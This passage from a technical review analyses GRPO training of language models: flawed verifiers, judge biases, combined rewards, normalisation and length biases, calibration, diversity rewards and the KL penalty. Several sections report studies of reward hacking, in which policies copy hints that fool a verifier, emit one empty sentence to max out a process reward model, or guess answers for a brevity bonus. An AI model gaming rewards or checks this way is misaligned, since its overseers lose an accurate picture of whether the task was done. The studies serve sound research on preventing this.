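| 13% | 80% | 7% | 86% |
| 8% | 90% | 2% | 92% |

Correctness rises at first because probability moves from the rejected answer to both accepted answers. It peaks at about 17%, then falls as probability also moves from the correct answer to the accepted error. With unlimited training, the accepted error's probability would approach 100%. If the correct answer starts at 20% and the accepted error at 10%, the first two columns swap, and the correct answer's probability would approach 100% instead. The same flawed verifier can therefore improve J or severely reduce it, depending on the starting probabilities.

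Both accepted answers receive the same reward. At the exact optimum of the shared goal, which includes the KL penalty, the ratio of their probabilities would be the same as in the reference model. In this example, the growth comes from following the gradient without a penalty, because the gradient more strongly reinforces the more common of two equally rewarded answers.

In a real network the answers share parameters, which moves the threshold. The general condition is

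$$q\;>\;-\,\frac{(s_{\mathrm{err}}-s_{\mathrm{cor}})\cdot(s_{\mathrm{cor}}-s_{\mathrm{rej}})}{\|s_{\mathrm{err}}-s_{\mathrm{cor}}\|^2}.$$

Rearranging this shows that the threshold is below one half exactly when s_err is further from s_rej than s_cor is. For example, suppose two features determine an answer's logit: how closely the answer follows a hint in the prompt, and how much of the required work it does. The rejected answer has the values (0, 0), the correct answer (1, 1) and the accepted error (2, 0). The leakage and the threshold are then both zero, so the hacked share grows no matter how rare the accepted error is. If the accepted error had the values (1, 0) instead, the threshold would be 1 and the hacked share would always shrink.

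Moya and colleagues saw both kinds of outcome in small simulations with shared parameters that followed the exact gradient instead of using GRPO. The verifier initially accepted two thirds of answers. When 10% of these were errors, reward and correctness both rose throughout. At 30%, the hacked share grew even though most accepted answers were correct, and correctness rose before it fell. At 50%, correctness fell from the start.

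They also ran GRPO on a language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, using a substitution key in the prompt. The verifier checked only the last pair of the twelve-digit result. Each prompt included a hint with the right final pair and a wrong beginning, so the verifier accepted a copied hint even though the full answer was wrong. Before GRPO, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. The table shows results on test prompts for two such mixtures, with the GRPO figures averaged over five runs.

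| Demonstrations: correct / copied / rejected | Stage | Accepted | Correct | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 30% / 40% | Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | 56.2% |
| | After GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.8% |
| 40% / 40% / 20% | Before GRPO | 80.5% | 31.2% | 61.2% |
| | After GRPO | 98.8% | 0.5% | 99.5% |

Someone who saw only the acceptance rate would have considered these runs a success, and the paper proves that such errors cannot, in general, be detected from the training record alone. But the experiment was small. It used a model with half a billion parameters, sampled only 320 answers per run over 20 rounds, and tested the model on 32 prompts with four answers each. Training had no KL penalty. The researchers had also taught the model to copy the hint, so accepted errors already outnumbered correct answers when GRPO started. The result therefore shows that GRPO can amplify an established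 behaviour very quickly, but not how such a behaviour begins. The experiment also didn't test the threshold, because no GRPO run started with few accepted errors.

### Reward models for open-ended answers

Essays and advice have no known solution to compare with, so GRPO needs a reward learned from preferences. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin et al., 2026) argues that a single score suits this purpose poorly. A policy can raise an overall score by improving whichever of helpfulness, accuracy, safety and style affects it most, while the others get worse.

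Their alternative reward compares answers along three learned dimensions. It computes a separate advantage for each dimension, puts all three on the same scale and adds them with weights that depend on the prompt. If the differences between answers begin to concentrate in one dimension, a controller reduces that dimension's weight and strengthens the KL penalty. The researchers trained both kinds of reward model on the same preference data and used each to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, GRPO on a single score reached a length-adjusted win rate of 41.9% on AlpacaEval 2, and their method reached 56.5%. Its answers were also shorter, averaging 1,600 in length compared with 1,893.

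This comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the controller also adjusts the training. With two other training methods, the three-dimensional reward gave slightly lower length-adjusted win rates than the single score (39.5% against 42.6%, and 39.0% against 40.4%). Those methods combine the dimensions into one number before the update, so the gain seems to depend on keeping the dimensions separate during training. GPT-4 Turbo judged all the answers, so the results may also reflect that model's preferences.

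A single learned score does not always fail. *DeepSeekMath* improved its model's results on the MATH benchmark using GRPO with a learned reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues also used GRPO with a learned reward to improve open-ended answers, at least as rated by an AI judge. The DeepSeek-R1 report's warning applies to large-scale training, where the policy has many more chances to find answers that the reward model overrates.

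### Scores for each reasoning step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. In principle, it should catch a correct answer reached through a bad argument, which an answer check would accept. In *Reward Under Attack* (March 2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues tested whether GRPO would improve reasoning with a process reward model as the only reward. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with each of two such reward models on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition.

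Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates after each step how likely a solution is to succeed. The researchers used its final estimate as the reward. During training, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 as the policy learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. Accuracy on the same problems never exceeded 3–4%.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is used to find the first wrong step in a solution, so the reward was the lowest score given to any step in the solution. The reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, and the reward had no term for progress towards an answer. Adding a check of the final answer would remove the incentive for this particular response.

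To find out what the Skywork reward had reinforced, Tiwari and colleagues then reworded the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The policy had not trained on these problems.

| Solutions | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |
| Trained policy, original wording | 0.641 |

Training raised the reward by 0.395, and rewording the solutions removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain, so this part depended on phrasing. The other 57% survived rewording, but this does not show that reasoning improved, since the policy solved almost none of its training problems. The reward model may also have responded to the structure of the solutions or to plausible but false claims, both of which rewording preserves.

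Testing for sensitivity to wording before training might not have given any warning. Rewording ordinary solutions changed the scores from the Qwen model and a larger, 7-billion-parameter Skywork model by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. The length bias in Park and colleagues' DPO runs was similarly hard to see in the recorded answers.

In tests with damaged solutions, deleting the question lowered the average score by only 0.07 for the Qwen model and 0.20 for the larger Skywork model. Inserting an unfounded assumption into the reasoning lowered the Qwen average by 0.78 but the Skywork average by only 0.15. Although the Qwen model was better at detecting unfounded assumptions, a policy that made no claims at all still exploited it.

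The choice of task probably made the outcome worse. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solves hardly any AIME problems, so GRPO had few correct solutions to reinforce, and accuracy was already too low to fall much. The experiment shows that these two reward models alone cannot teach a weak model to solve very hard problems. They might still help on easier problems, or when combined with a check of the final answer.

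### Model judges

A developer can also have a general language model grade each answer, often against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. This judge can assess qualities that no program can check, but the policy may learn to exploit the judge's biases instead of meeting the criteria. Moya and colleagues cite a 2026 study of judge-based rewards by Wang and co-authors, which distinguishes how easily a model discovers a judge's bias from how strongly it exploits it. They also cite work by Kenton and co-authors that uses debate to provide the judge with criticism of the answers.

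GRPO's advantage formula suggests why the distinction between discovery and exploitation matters. Suppose a judge marks eight equally good answers out of 10, giving 7.1 to the two with headings and 7.0 to the other six. The answers with headings then have an advantage of +1.73 and the rest have −0.58. A verifier that found two correct answers among eight would produce the same advantages, so a bias of 0.1 marks has the same effect on the update here as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

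The bias matters less when the answers differ in quality. If those differences typically make the marks in a group vary by a whole point, a bias of a tenth of a point shifts an advantage by only about 0.1. Small biases are therefore most dangerous when the judge gives the policy's answers nearly equal marks, which is likely late in training. The bias may also have no effect until the policy happens to write some answers with headings.

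### Adding rewards together

Developers often want answers that are correct and also short, fast or well formatted. The simplest approach is to add a reward for each goal, but Li and colleagues show that this can fail even when each reward measures exactly what it should. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on hard mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. In the table, pass@4 is the proportion of held-out problems for which at least one of four answers is correct.

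| Reward | Pass@4 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 0.220 | 9 |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 0.213 | 9 |
| The lower of the two rewards | 0.219 | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 0.581 | 175 |

With either weighted sum, the model stopped showing any work and guessed a number. A guess always earns the brevity reward, whereas a long, serious attempt earns the correctness reward only if it succeeds. If it succeeds with probability ρ, it earns ρ on average under equal weights, and a wrong guess earns 1. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the attempt earns more on average only if ρ exceeds one ninth, so the same weights can favour serious attempts on easy problems and guessing on hard ones.

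Dividing by the standard deviation makes a small weight even less effective. Suppose a group of four contains no correct answer and one short one. With a brevity weight of 0.1, the rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, and the short answer has an advantage of 1.73. The advantage would be the same with a weight of 1, so the weight has no effect on the update for the hardest problems. The collapse has other causes too, since a variant of GRPO without the division still fell to 0.212 with equal weights.

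Results with a second extra reward also show that no single weight is reliably safe. Li and colleagues imitated a grading flaw by rewarding negative final answers, with weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for a negative answer. Qwen3-4B was almost unaffected and scored 0.616. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B answered nearly every problem with a negative number, and its score fell from 0.140 before training to 0.040. Lowering the extra reward's weight delayed the smaller model's collapse but never prevented it.

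The same thing happened with programs. Training Qwen3-4B with equally weighted rewards for passing all the tests and for running in less than 60 milliseconds reduced its pass@4 from 0.459 to 0.350. Training with the test reward alone raised it to 0.593.

The method in the last row of the table rewards brevity only when the answer is correct. A wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns ½, and a short correct answer earns 1. Compared with training on correctness alone, this method made answers 44% shorter and lowered pass@4 by about 5 points. Taking the lower of the correctness and length rewards also gives wrong answers nothing, but it failed. The likely reason is that long correct solutions earn nothing either, and the model's answers averaged about 500 tokens at the start, so short lucky guesses could earn reward more easily than real solutions.

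Li and colleagues designed their extra rewards to be easy to earn, and rewards that are harder to earn without solving the task may do less damage. The conditional rule also depends entirely on the correctness check. If the verifier accepts a short wrong answer, that answer earns the full reward of 1.

Adding a second reward can sometimes discourage the policy from exploiting a flawed test. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the arithmetic game with the editable test and added a reward learned from demonstrations, which rewards the policy for answering as the demonstrations do. Training on the test alone quickly led to cheating. With the added reward, the model cheated very little and was almost as accurate as one trained on true correctness, even though 10% of the demonstrations were cheats. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, a much smaller share of cheats did lasting harm, but the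 demonstrations were used only to train the starting model, and GRPO then rewarded only passing the flawed test. A reward learned from demonstrations continues to discourage the exploit throughout training, as long as most of the demonstrations don't cheat.

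## Computing GRPO's update from a group of answers

GRPO can depart from the intended objective even when every reward is correct, because the steps that turn rewards into an update can change what training maximises. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and averages over each answer's tokens. The effects of these steps are easiest to see without the reference penalty and in the first update on a new group, when clipping does nothing.

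### Right-or-wrong rewards

In a group of G answers, k are right and get reward 1, and the rest are wrong and get reward 0. The mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is σ_G = √(k(G−k))/G. Each right answer therefore has an advantage of √((G−k)/k), and each wrong answer has an advantage of −√(k/(G−k)).

Write s_i for the score gradient of answer i, which is the gradient of its log-probability. Let s̄₊ and s̄₋ be the averages of s_i over the right and wrong answers. GRPO's update is then

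$$\frac1G\sum_i A_i s_i=\frac1G\left[k\sqrt{\tfrac{G-k}{k}}\,\bar s_+-(G-k)\sqrt{\tfrac{k}{G-k}}\,\bar s_-\right]=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-).$$

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls this the group-standard-deviation identity because the factor in front is σ_G, the group standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Without the division, the factor would be σ_G². The table gives both factors for groups of eight answers.

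| Right answers | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Factor with division | Factor without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Adjusting the learning rate can offset a change in overall size, so the ratios between rows matter more than their absolute sizes. A group with one right answer has 66% of the factor of an evenly split group with division by σ_G, and 44% without it. The division therefore shifts weight towards prompts that the model nearly always or hardly ever answers correctly.

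If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the group contributes nothing. When the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, this happens to a group of G answers with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. On average, 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64 would contribute nothing. The model had solved about 11% of the problems either every time or never, so larger groups would hardly help with those.

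The prompt can greatly change how many groups contain both right and wrong answers. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With no worked examples in the prompt, the model solved 0.08% of the problems, so more than 99% of groups of eight would have been entirely wrong. With three examples, it solved 18.3%, and about 80% of groups had both right and wrong answers.

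The GRPO variant DAPO discards unanimous groups and samples more to replace them. If the replacements come from other prompts drawn at random, the average direction of the update stays the same and each batch contains more useful groups. Resampling the same prompt until its group is mixed would change the objective. For a prompt with p = 0.05, only a third of groups of eight are mixed, so the prompt would have three times its usual weight.

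### A bias that appears only in mixed groups

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines mixed groups, in which the answers don't all get the same reward. Its main analysis leaves out the division by σ_G. An answer's exact advantage is then its reward minus p, which GRPO estimates as the reward minus the group mean. In mixed groups, this estimate is too low on average when p is below one half and too high when p is above it. With at most eight answers per group, and p equally likely to take any value below 0.25, the estimate is too low more than 78% of the time.

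Even so, the update points in the right direction on average. At p = 0.05 and G = 8, a right answer's exact advantage is 0.95, and its average in mixed groups is 0.83. A wrong answer's exact advantage is −0.05, but its average in mixed groups is about −0.145. This larger penalty offsets the zero advantage in all-wrong groups. Averaged over every group, both advantages are seven eighths of their exact values, which a higher learning rate can offset. Yang and colleagues themselves note that the group mean is unbiased before any selection.

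Their remedy tracks the model's recent accuracy and gives more weight to prompts that are hard relative to it. It improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. The gain may have come from the extra weight on hard prompts, since the average gradient for each prompt already pointed in the right direction.

### The arcsine objective

The identity also reveals what GRPO maximises on average. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average score gradients of all the right and all the wrong answers that the policy could give to a prompt. The gradient of the success rate p is pμ₊. Score gradients average zero over the whole policy because probabilities always sum to 1, a fact that Shen and colleagues use to derive the standard policy gradient. Hence pμ₊ + (1−p)μ₋ = 0, and

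$$\nabla p=p(1-p)(\mu_+-\mu_-).$$

In a large group, k/G is close to p, so GRPO's update approaches

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(\mu_+-\mu_-)=\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big).$$

With large groups, GRPO therefore ascends the average of 2·arcsin√p over prompts. Without the division, the update is proportional to ∇p, and training ascends the average success rate. Bay and Yearick credit the arcsine result to Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), whose *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* derives a similar objective for training on pass@K, the chance that at least one of K answers is right.

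Raising one prompt's success rate from 0.90 to 0.98 gains 0.36 on the arcsine scale. Raising another's from 0.50 to 0.60 gains only 0.20, even though it adds ten correct answers per hundred attempts instead of eight. The scale is symmetric, so going from 0.02 to 0.10 also gains 0.36. The average success rate and the arcsine objective are both highest when the model solves every prompt. If limited capacity prevents this, the model may have to trade one prompt against another, and GRPO can then lower the average success rate to make gains on prompts with success rates near 0 or 1.

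The strength of this difficulty bias depends on the group size, G. Groups of two or three have no bias, because every mixed group has the same standard deviation and the division only rescales the whole update. If we average the identity over all possible values of k in groups of eight, raising the success rate from 0.90 to 0.98 counts 1.05 times as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.60. In very large groups, it counts 1.79 times as much. Near p = 0 or 1, a small gain in success rate counts up to 1.4 times as much as the same gain at p = 0.5 when G is 8, and up to four times as much when G is 64, the size that *DeepSeekMath* used.

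Small groups weaken the bias because very hard and very easy prompts seldom produce a group with both right and wrong answers. In Bay and Yearick's difficulty data, prompts with success rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 account for 13.9% of the total update size without the division and, in the limit of large groups, 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% without the division and 17.0% with it.

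In the simulation, dividing by σ_G also appeared to help with hard prompts. After 150 steps, GRPO's average success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts was 0.99, compared with 0.88 without the division. But each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so progress on one could not reduce success on another. At the same learning rate, dividing by σ_G also makes every update at least twice as large, which may explain part of the difference.

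The extra weight is an error if the people training the model want as many correct answers as possible. It may suit them if they care more about solving very hard problems or making nearly reliable answers fully reliable.

### Length bias and its corrections

The original GRPO objective averages over the tokens in each answer, then over the answers. With an advantage of −1, each token has a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token wrong answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token one. Training therefore discourages each token less in a long wrong answer than in a short one. When answers are right, it reinforces each token more in a short answer than in a long one.

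Liu and co-authors identified this problem in 2025 and proposed Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), which removes the division by both length and standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) report in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that Liu and co-authors found the length division pushed models towards longer outputs. This effect is expected on hard problems, where most answers are wrong.

DAPO keeps the standard deviation but averages over all the tokens in a group, so every token has the same weight before it is multiplied by its advantage. *Balanced Aggregation* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that long answers then have more influence in total. It proposes averaging over the tokens of the right answers and of the wrong answers separately, then weighting the two averages by the number of answers in each set. The table shows each token's weight, multiplied by 1,000, under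 the three rules for a group with two right answers (advantage +1) and two wrong answers (advantage −1).

| Answer | Tokens | Average per answer (GRPO) | Average over all tokens (DAPO) | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 100 | +2.50 | +0.63 | +1.25 |
| Right | 300 | +0.83 | +0.63 | +1.25 |
| Wrong | 200 | −1.25 | −0.63 | −0.42 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −0.25 | −0.63 | −0.42 |

Under the DAPO rule, the 1,200 tokens of wrong answers have three times the total weight of the 400 tokens of right ones. The exact gradient of the success rate also has more terms for longer answers, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. So although Zeng and colleagues call the imbalance a bias, it is not in itself a departure from the intended objective, though it can make training less stable. The DAPO rule does depart from the exact gradient by dividing by the group's total token count,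 which gives prompts with long answers less weight. Dr. GRPO avoids this by dividing by a constant.

Answer length also affects the tokens that several answers share. If all four answers in the table begin with the same sentence, that sentence led to right and wrong answers equally often, so its weights should cancel. They do under the DAPO rule. Under GRPO's rule, each shared token has a net weight of +1.83, so training reinforces the sentence only because the right answers were shorter. The balanced rule has the same flaw, with a net weight of +1.67. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove in general that shared openings receive a signal unrelated to their quality unless all answers have equal weight. Changes to the first tokens also affect everything the model writes after them.

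An opening shared by only some of the answers can carry useful information. Suppose a group has four right and four wrong answers. If four answers begin with the same step and three of them are right, their advantages on that step add up to +2, and if the other four share a different first step, the sum for that step is −2. Sullivan and Koller, in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that GRPO with one reward per answer is equivalent, under mild assumptions, to training with rewards for individual steps. They also find that an uneven spread of steps across the group can hinder both the search for new solutions and the use of good ones.

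### Overconfidence about uncertain outcomes

With right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation leaves the best possible policy unchanged, but it can change that policy when the model has to predict an uncertain event. Bereket and Leskovec studied a task in which the model states the probability of an outcome and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. On average, this reward is highest when the model states the true probability.

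Suppose an event happens 80% of the time and a group contains two predictions, 0.80 and 0.99. If the event happens, 0.99 earns 0.21 more than 0.80. If it doesn't, 0.99 earns 3.00 less. On average, 0.80 earns 0.43 more, so the reward correctly favours it. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so in a group of two, the answer with the higher reward gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however large the difference. The prediction of 0.99 therefore gets +1 in 80% of cases and −1 in 20%, an average of +0.6, and training favours the overconfident answer.

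This happens because all the answers in a group share one random outcome. When predictions are above one half and the likely event doesn't happen, rewards vary widely within the group, so dividing by their standard deviation shrinks the advantages in the groups with heavy penalties. The imbalance grows as the policy becomes more confident.

Bereket and Leskovec first trained a minimal model on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. GRPO drove the predictions to 1% or 99%, the most extreme values allowed. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a gene would have a strong effect on a cell, using data from real experiments. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

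| Training | Calibration error, artificial data | Calibration error, gene data | Accuracy, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy hardly differs, because it depends only on whether a prediction falls above or below one half. A developer who tracked only accuracy would not notice that the stated probabilities had become useless. Removing one division fixed the problem in both experiments, with the data and reward unchanged.

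### Rewards that depend on the other answers

Subtracting the group mean is harmless as long as an answer does not affect the other answers' rewards. But some developers reward variety, so an answer gets a higher reward if it differs from the rest of its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the subtraction then changes the objective.

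The problem is clearest in a group of two. A bonus for the difference between the answers adds the same amount to both rewards, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean reward. Two different good answers therefore get advantages of zero, just as two copies of one good answer do, however large the bonus.

An answer can affect the group's total reward through its own reward and through the rewards of the others. The gradient of the total weights these two effects equally. GRPO multiplies the effect on the others by −1/(G−1), so it favours answers that lower the rest of the group's rewards. A symmetric bonus for pairwise differences therefore gets only (G−2)/(2(G−1)) of the weight it has in the gradient of the total. This fraction is zero in a group of two, 1/3 in a group of four and 3/7 in a group of eight, and it stays below one half for any group size.

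For some rewards, Gao, Shi and colleagues can calculate the final policy that training produces. Suppose a developer wants the model to give three answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, perhaps to match a survey. Each answer's reward is twice its target probability, minus the share of the other answers in its group that are identical to it. For GRPO without the division, their formula gives the following final policies.

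| Training | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| GRPO, G = 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, G = 4 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| GRPO, G = 8 | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| GRPO, very large G | 80% | 20% | 0% |

They tested this with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the distribution of human answers to each. The model's squared error was 0.20 before training. GRPO with groups of two raised it to 0.49, because the model settled on the majority answer. Their corrected method, Team-GRPO, credits each answer in proportion to how much it changes the group's mean reward. With the same group size, it reduced the error to 0.08.

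Increasing the bonus's weight can also work in some cases. A symmetric bonus needs three times its original weight in groups of four and 7/3 times in groups of eight, but no increase is enough in groups of two. When the bonus also depends on each answer's quality, no weight makes the correction exact, but the best weight tested for such rewards recovered an average of 96% of the optimal objective in groups of eight, compared with 11% in groups of two. Team-GRPO is noisier than ordinary mean subtraction, so a developer with large groups and a simple diversity bonus may gain little by switching to it.

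### The optimiser and clipping

GRPO's update then passes through an optimiser, usually AdamW, which divides the update by the size of recent gradients. Fontana and colleagues prove that, without a reference penalty, multiplying every reward by the same constant has no effect on training with AdamW. The proof assumes that a small constant in AdamW's denominator is negligible, which may not hold if a developer sets it as high as 10⁻⁵. The result covers only a factor common to all rewards, so AdamW does not cancel the difficulty bias, which weights some prompts more than others.

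If a method uses a reference penalty but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the scale of the rewards matters. Doubling every reward in Dr. GRPO is equivalent to halving β, whereas in the original GRPO the division cancels the doubling. A developer who switches to Dr. GRPO and keeps the penalty therefore has to choose β again.

AdamW also has momentum, so each step carries over part of the previous ones. This weakens clipping when the algorithm takes several steps on the same answers. Once a token's probability ratio leaves the permitted range, clipping removes the reward signal that pushed it there, but momentum can keep moving the parameters in the same direction. Fontana and colleagues show that the policy can then drift further outside the range until the model generates new answers.

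They suggest that clipping may be unnecessary, since GRPO also works with only one step per batch, which leaves clipping inactive. But Hou's experiments support keeping it when a run reuses its answers. He took 32 consecutive steps on each batch, so the last steps used answers from a much older version of the model. Accuracy was 52% to 54% with clipping, about the same as with fresh answers, and 46% to 49% without it. Clipping helped in these runs even though momentum makes its limits imprecise.

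### How much the corrections matter in practice

For ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, experiments have found much smaller effects than the calibration and diversity results might suggest. Hou compared four variants of GRPO on GSM8K, running each twice for 80 steps. Their average accuracies ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, and repeat runs of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points. Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4%, against 52.6% for one run of the standard method, so its lead is no larger than the variation between runs.

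Each group had eight answers, and theory also predicts a mild difficulty bias at that size. The runs were short and the model's answers averaged little more than 100 tokens, so length bias had little chance to build up. The experiment cannot show whether the corrections matter in long runs with answers of many thousands of tokens.

Zeng and colleagues trained for 500 steps with groups of 16 and answers of up to 2,048 or 8,192 tokens, changing only how the update averages over tokens. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on six benchmarks at the last step.

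| Model and training problems | Average per answer | Average over all tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5 | 33.6 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 |

No rule was best in every setting. At each run's best checkpoint, the rules differed by less than 1.5 points, and the balanced rule led in only two of the four settings. The larger gaps at the end of training mostly reflect how much accuracy each run had lost since its peak. Averaging over all tokens tended to do better when answer lengths varied widely, and worse when right and wrong answers differed in average length. A developer can measure both the spread in length and the difference between right and wrong answers' average lengths on sampled answers before choosing a rule.

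Removing the standard deviation is therefore best justified when rewards depend on chance, because it prevents a large and repeatable error. With deterministic right-or-wrong rewards, removing it mainly changes which prompts get more weight, and the effect on accuracy may be too small to detect in a short run.

### How GRPO's comparisons differ from DPO's

GRPO's update can also be written as a sum over pairs of answers, which makes its relation to DPO explicit:

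$$\frac1G\sum_i A_i s_i=\frac{1}{G^2\sigma_G}\sum_{i<j}(r_i-r_j)(s_i-s_j).$$

Each pair pushes the better answer's probability up and the worse one's down, as a DPO step on that pair would, but the two methods weight pairs differently. DPO's weight on a pair, βσ(−βΔ), depends on the model's current probabilities for the two answers and on nothing else in the data.

In a group of two answers with unequal rewards, σ_G is half the reward difference, so the difference cancels and the update is ½(s_w − s_l) however large or small the difference is. GRPO then compares pairs of answers much as online DPO does, but its weight stays at one half, whereas DPO's weight starts at β/2 and shrinks as the model learns the preference.

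In larger groups, the weight on a pair also depends on the other answers. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) uses an example of four answers, a, b, c and d, with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2, to prove that GRPO is not equivalent to DPO. The first row of the table shows a and b alone, and the second adds c and d. In the third row, c and d both have rewards of 0.8.

| Rewards in the group | σ_G | Advantage of a | Advantage of b | Gap between a and b |
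|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.6 | 0.20 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, −0.2 | 0.44 | +1.31 | +0.40 | 0.91 |
| 1.0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.14 | +1.41 | −1.41 | 2.83 |

(Gaikwad gives the second gap as 0.89 because he rounds the standard deviation.) The gap between the advantages of a and b varies threefold, even though their rewards stay the same. Without division by the standard deviation, the gap would be 0.4 in every row. Adding worse answers to the group also lowers the group mean, so b goes from discouraged to encouraged, and this would happen without the division too. DPO would give the pair the same weight whatever other answers existed.

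Ten of the 33 methods that Gaikwad analyses reduce to the same form as DPO, so they share the same best ranking of answers, though they may reach it at different speeds. GRPO is not one of the ten, so replacing any of them with GRPO changes the objective as well as the algorithm.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether larger groups are better than pairs. *BiasGRPO* (2026), which trains models to show less social bias, found that groups of two did significantly worse than groups of four or eight. On one benchmark, GRPO cut the bias score from 0.029 to 0.014, while online DPO left it at 0.029. The paper attributes GRPO's advantage to comparing answers across a reasonably large group. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, online DPO did at least as well as GRPO. But on open-ended requests, DPO also benefited from a larger group, because each pair consisted of the highest-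 and lowest-scoring of several answers and was seldom a near tie.

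## Keeping GRPO close to the reference model

GRPO's reference penalty, weighted by β, is meant to keep the policy where the reward is still reliable. The usual version does not pull the policy back the way its formula suggests, and many developers now train without the penalty.

### What the penalty measures and how it pulls

Let δ be a sampled token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the model in training. The penalty on that token is

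$$D=\delta-\log\delta-1,\qquad \delta=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}.$$

The estimate D = δ − log δ − 1, where δ = π_ref/π_θ, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. If the token is sampled from the current policy, the average of δ is the sum of π_θ·(π_ref/π_θ) over all tokens, which is 1, so δ and −1 cancel on average. The average of D is therefore the average of −log δ, or log(π_θ/π_ref), which is KL(π_θ‖π_ref). Including δ − 1 usually makes the estimate less noisy.

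Training uses the gradient of D, however, and not its value. The software differentiates D with the sampled token held fixed, which gives

$$\nabla D=(1-\delta)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta.$$

Over the policy's own tokens, ∇log π_θ averages zero, so only the part with δ matters:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\delta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big]=-\sum\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\nabla\log\pi_\theta=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

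The gradient of KL(π_θ‖π_ref) is instead the average of log(π_θ/π_ref)·∇log π_θ. The two gradients differ because changing the policy also changes which tokens it samples, and differentiating D for a fixed token leaves this out.

Vojnovic and Yun derive this result for GRPO, and Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, trace the same problem through several open-source projects. They call the resulting pull incidental. Multiplying δ − 1 by any constant leaves the average value of D unchanged but multiplies the pull by that constant, and with a constant of zero there is no pull at all. They add that in a long answer the policy itself writes the text before each token, so the summed pull is not the gradient of any divergence between whole answers. (Both papers call KL(π_ref‖π) the "reverse" divergence, while others use that name for KL(π‖π_ref).)

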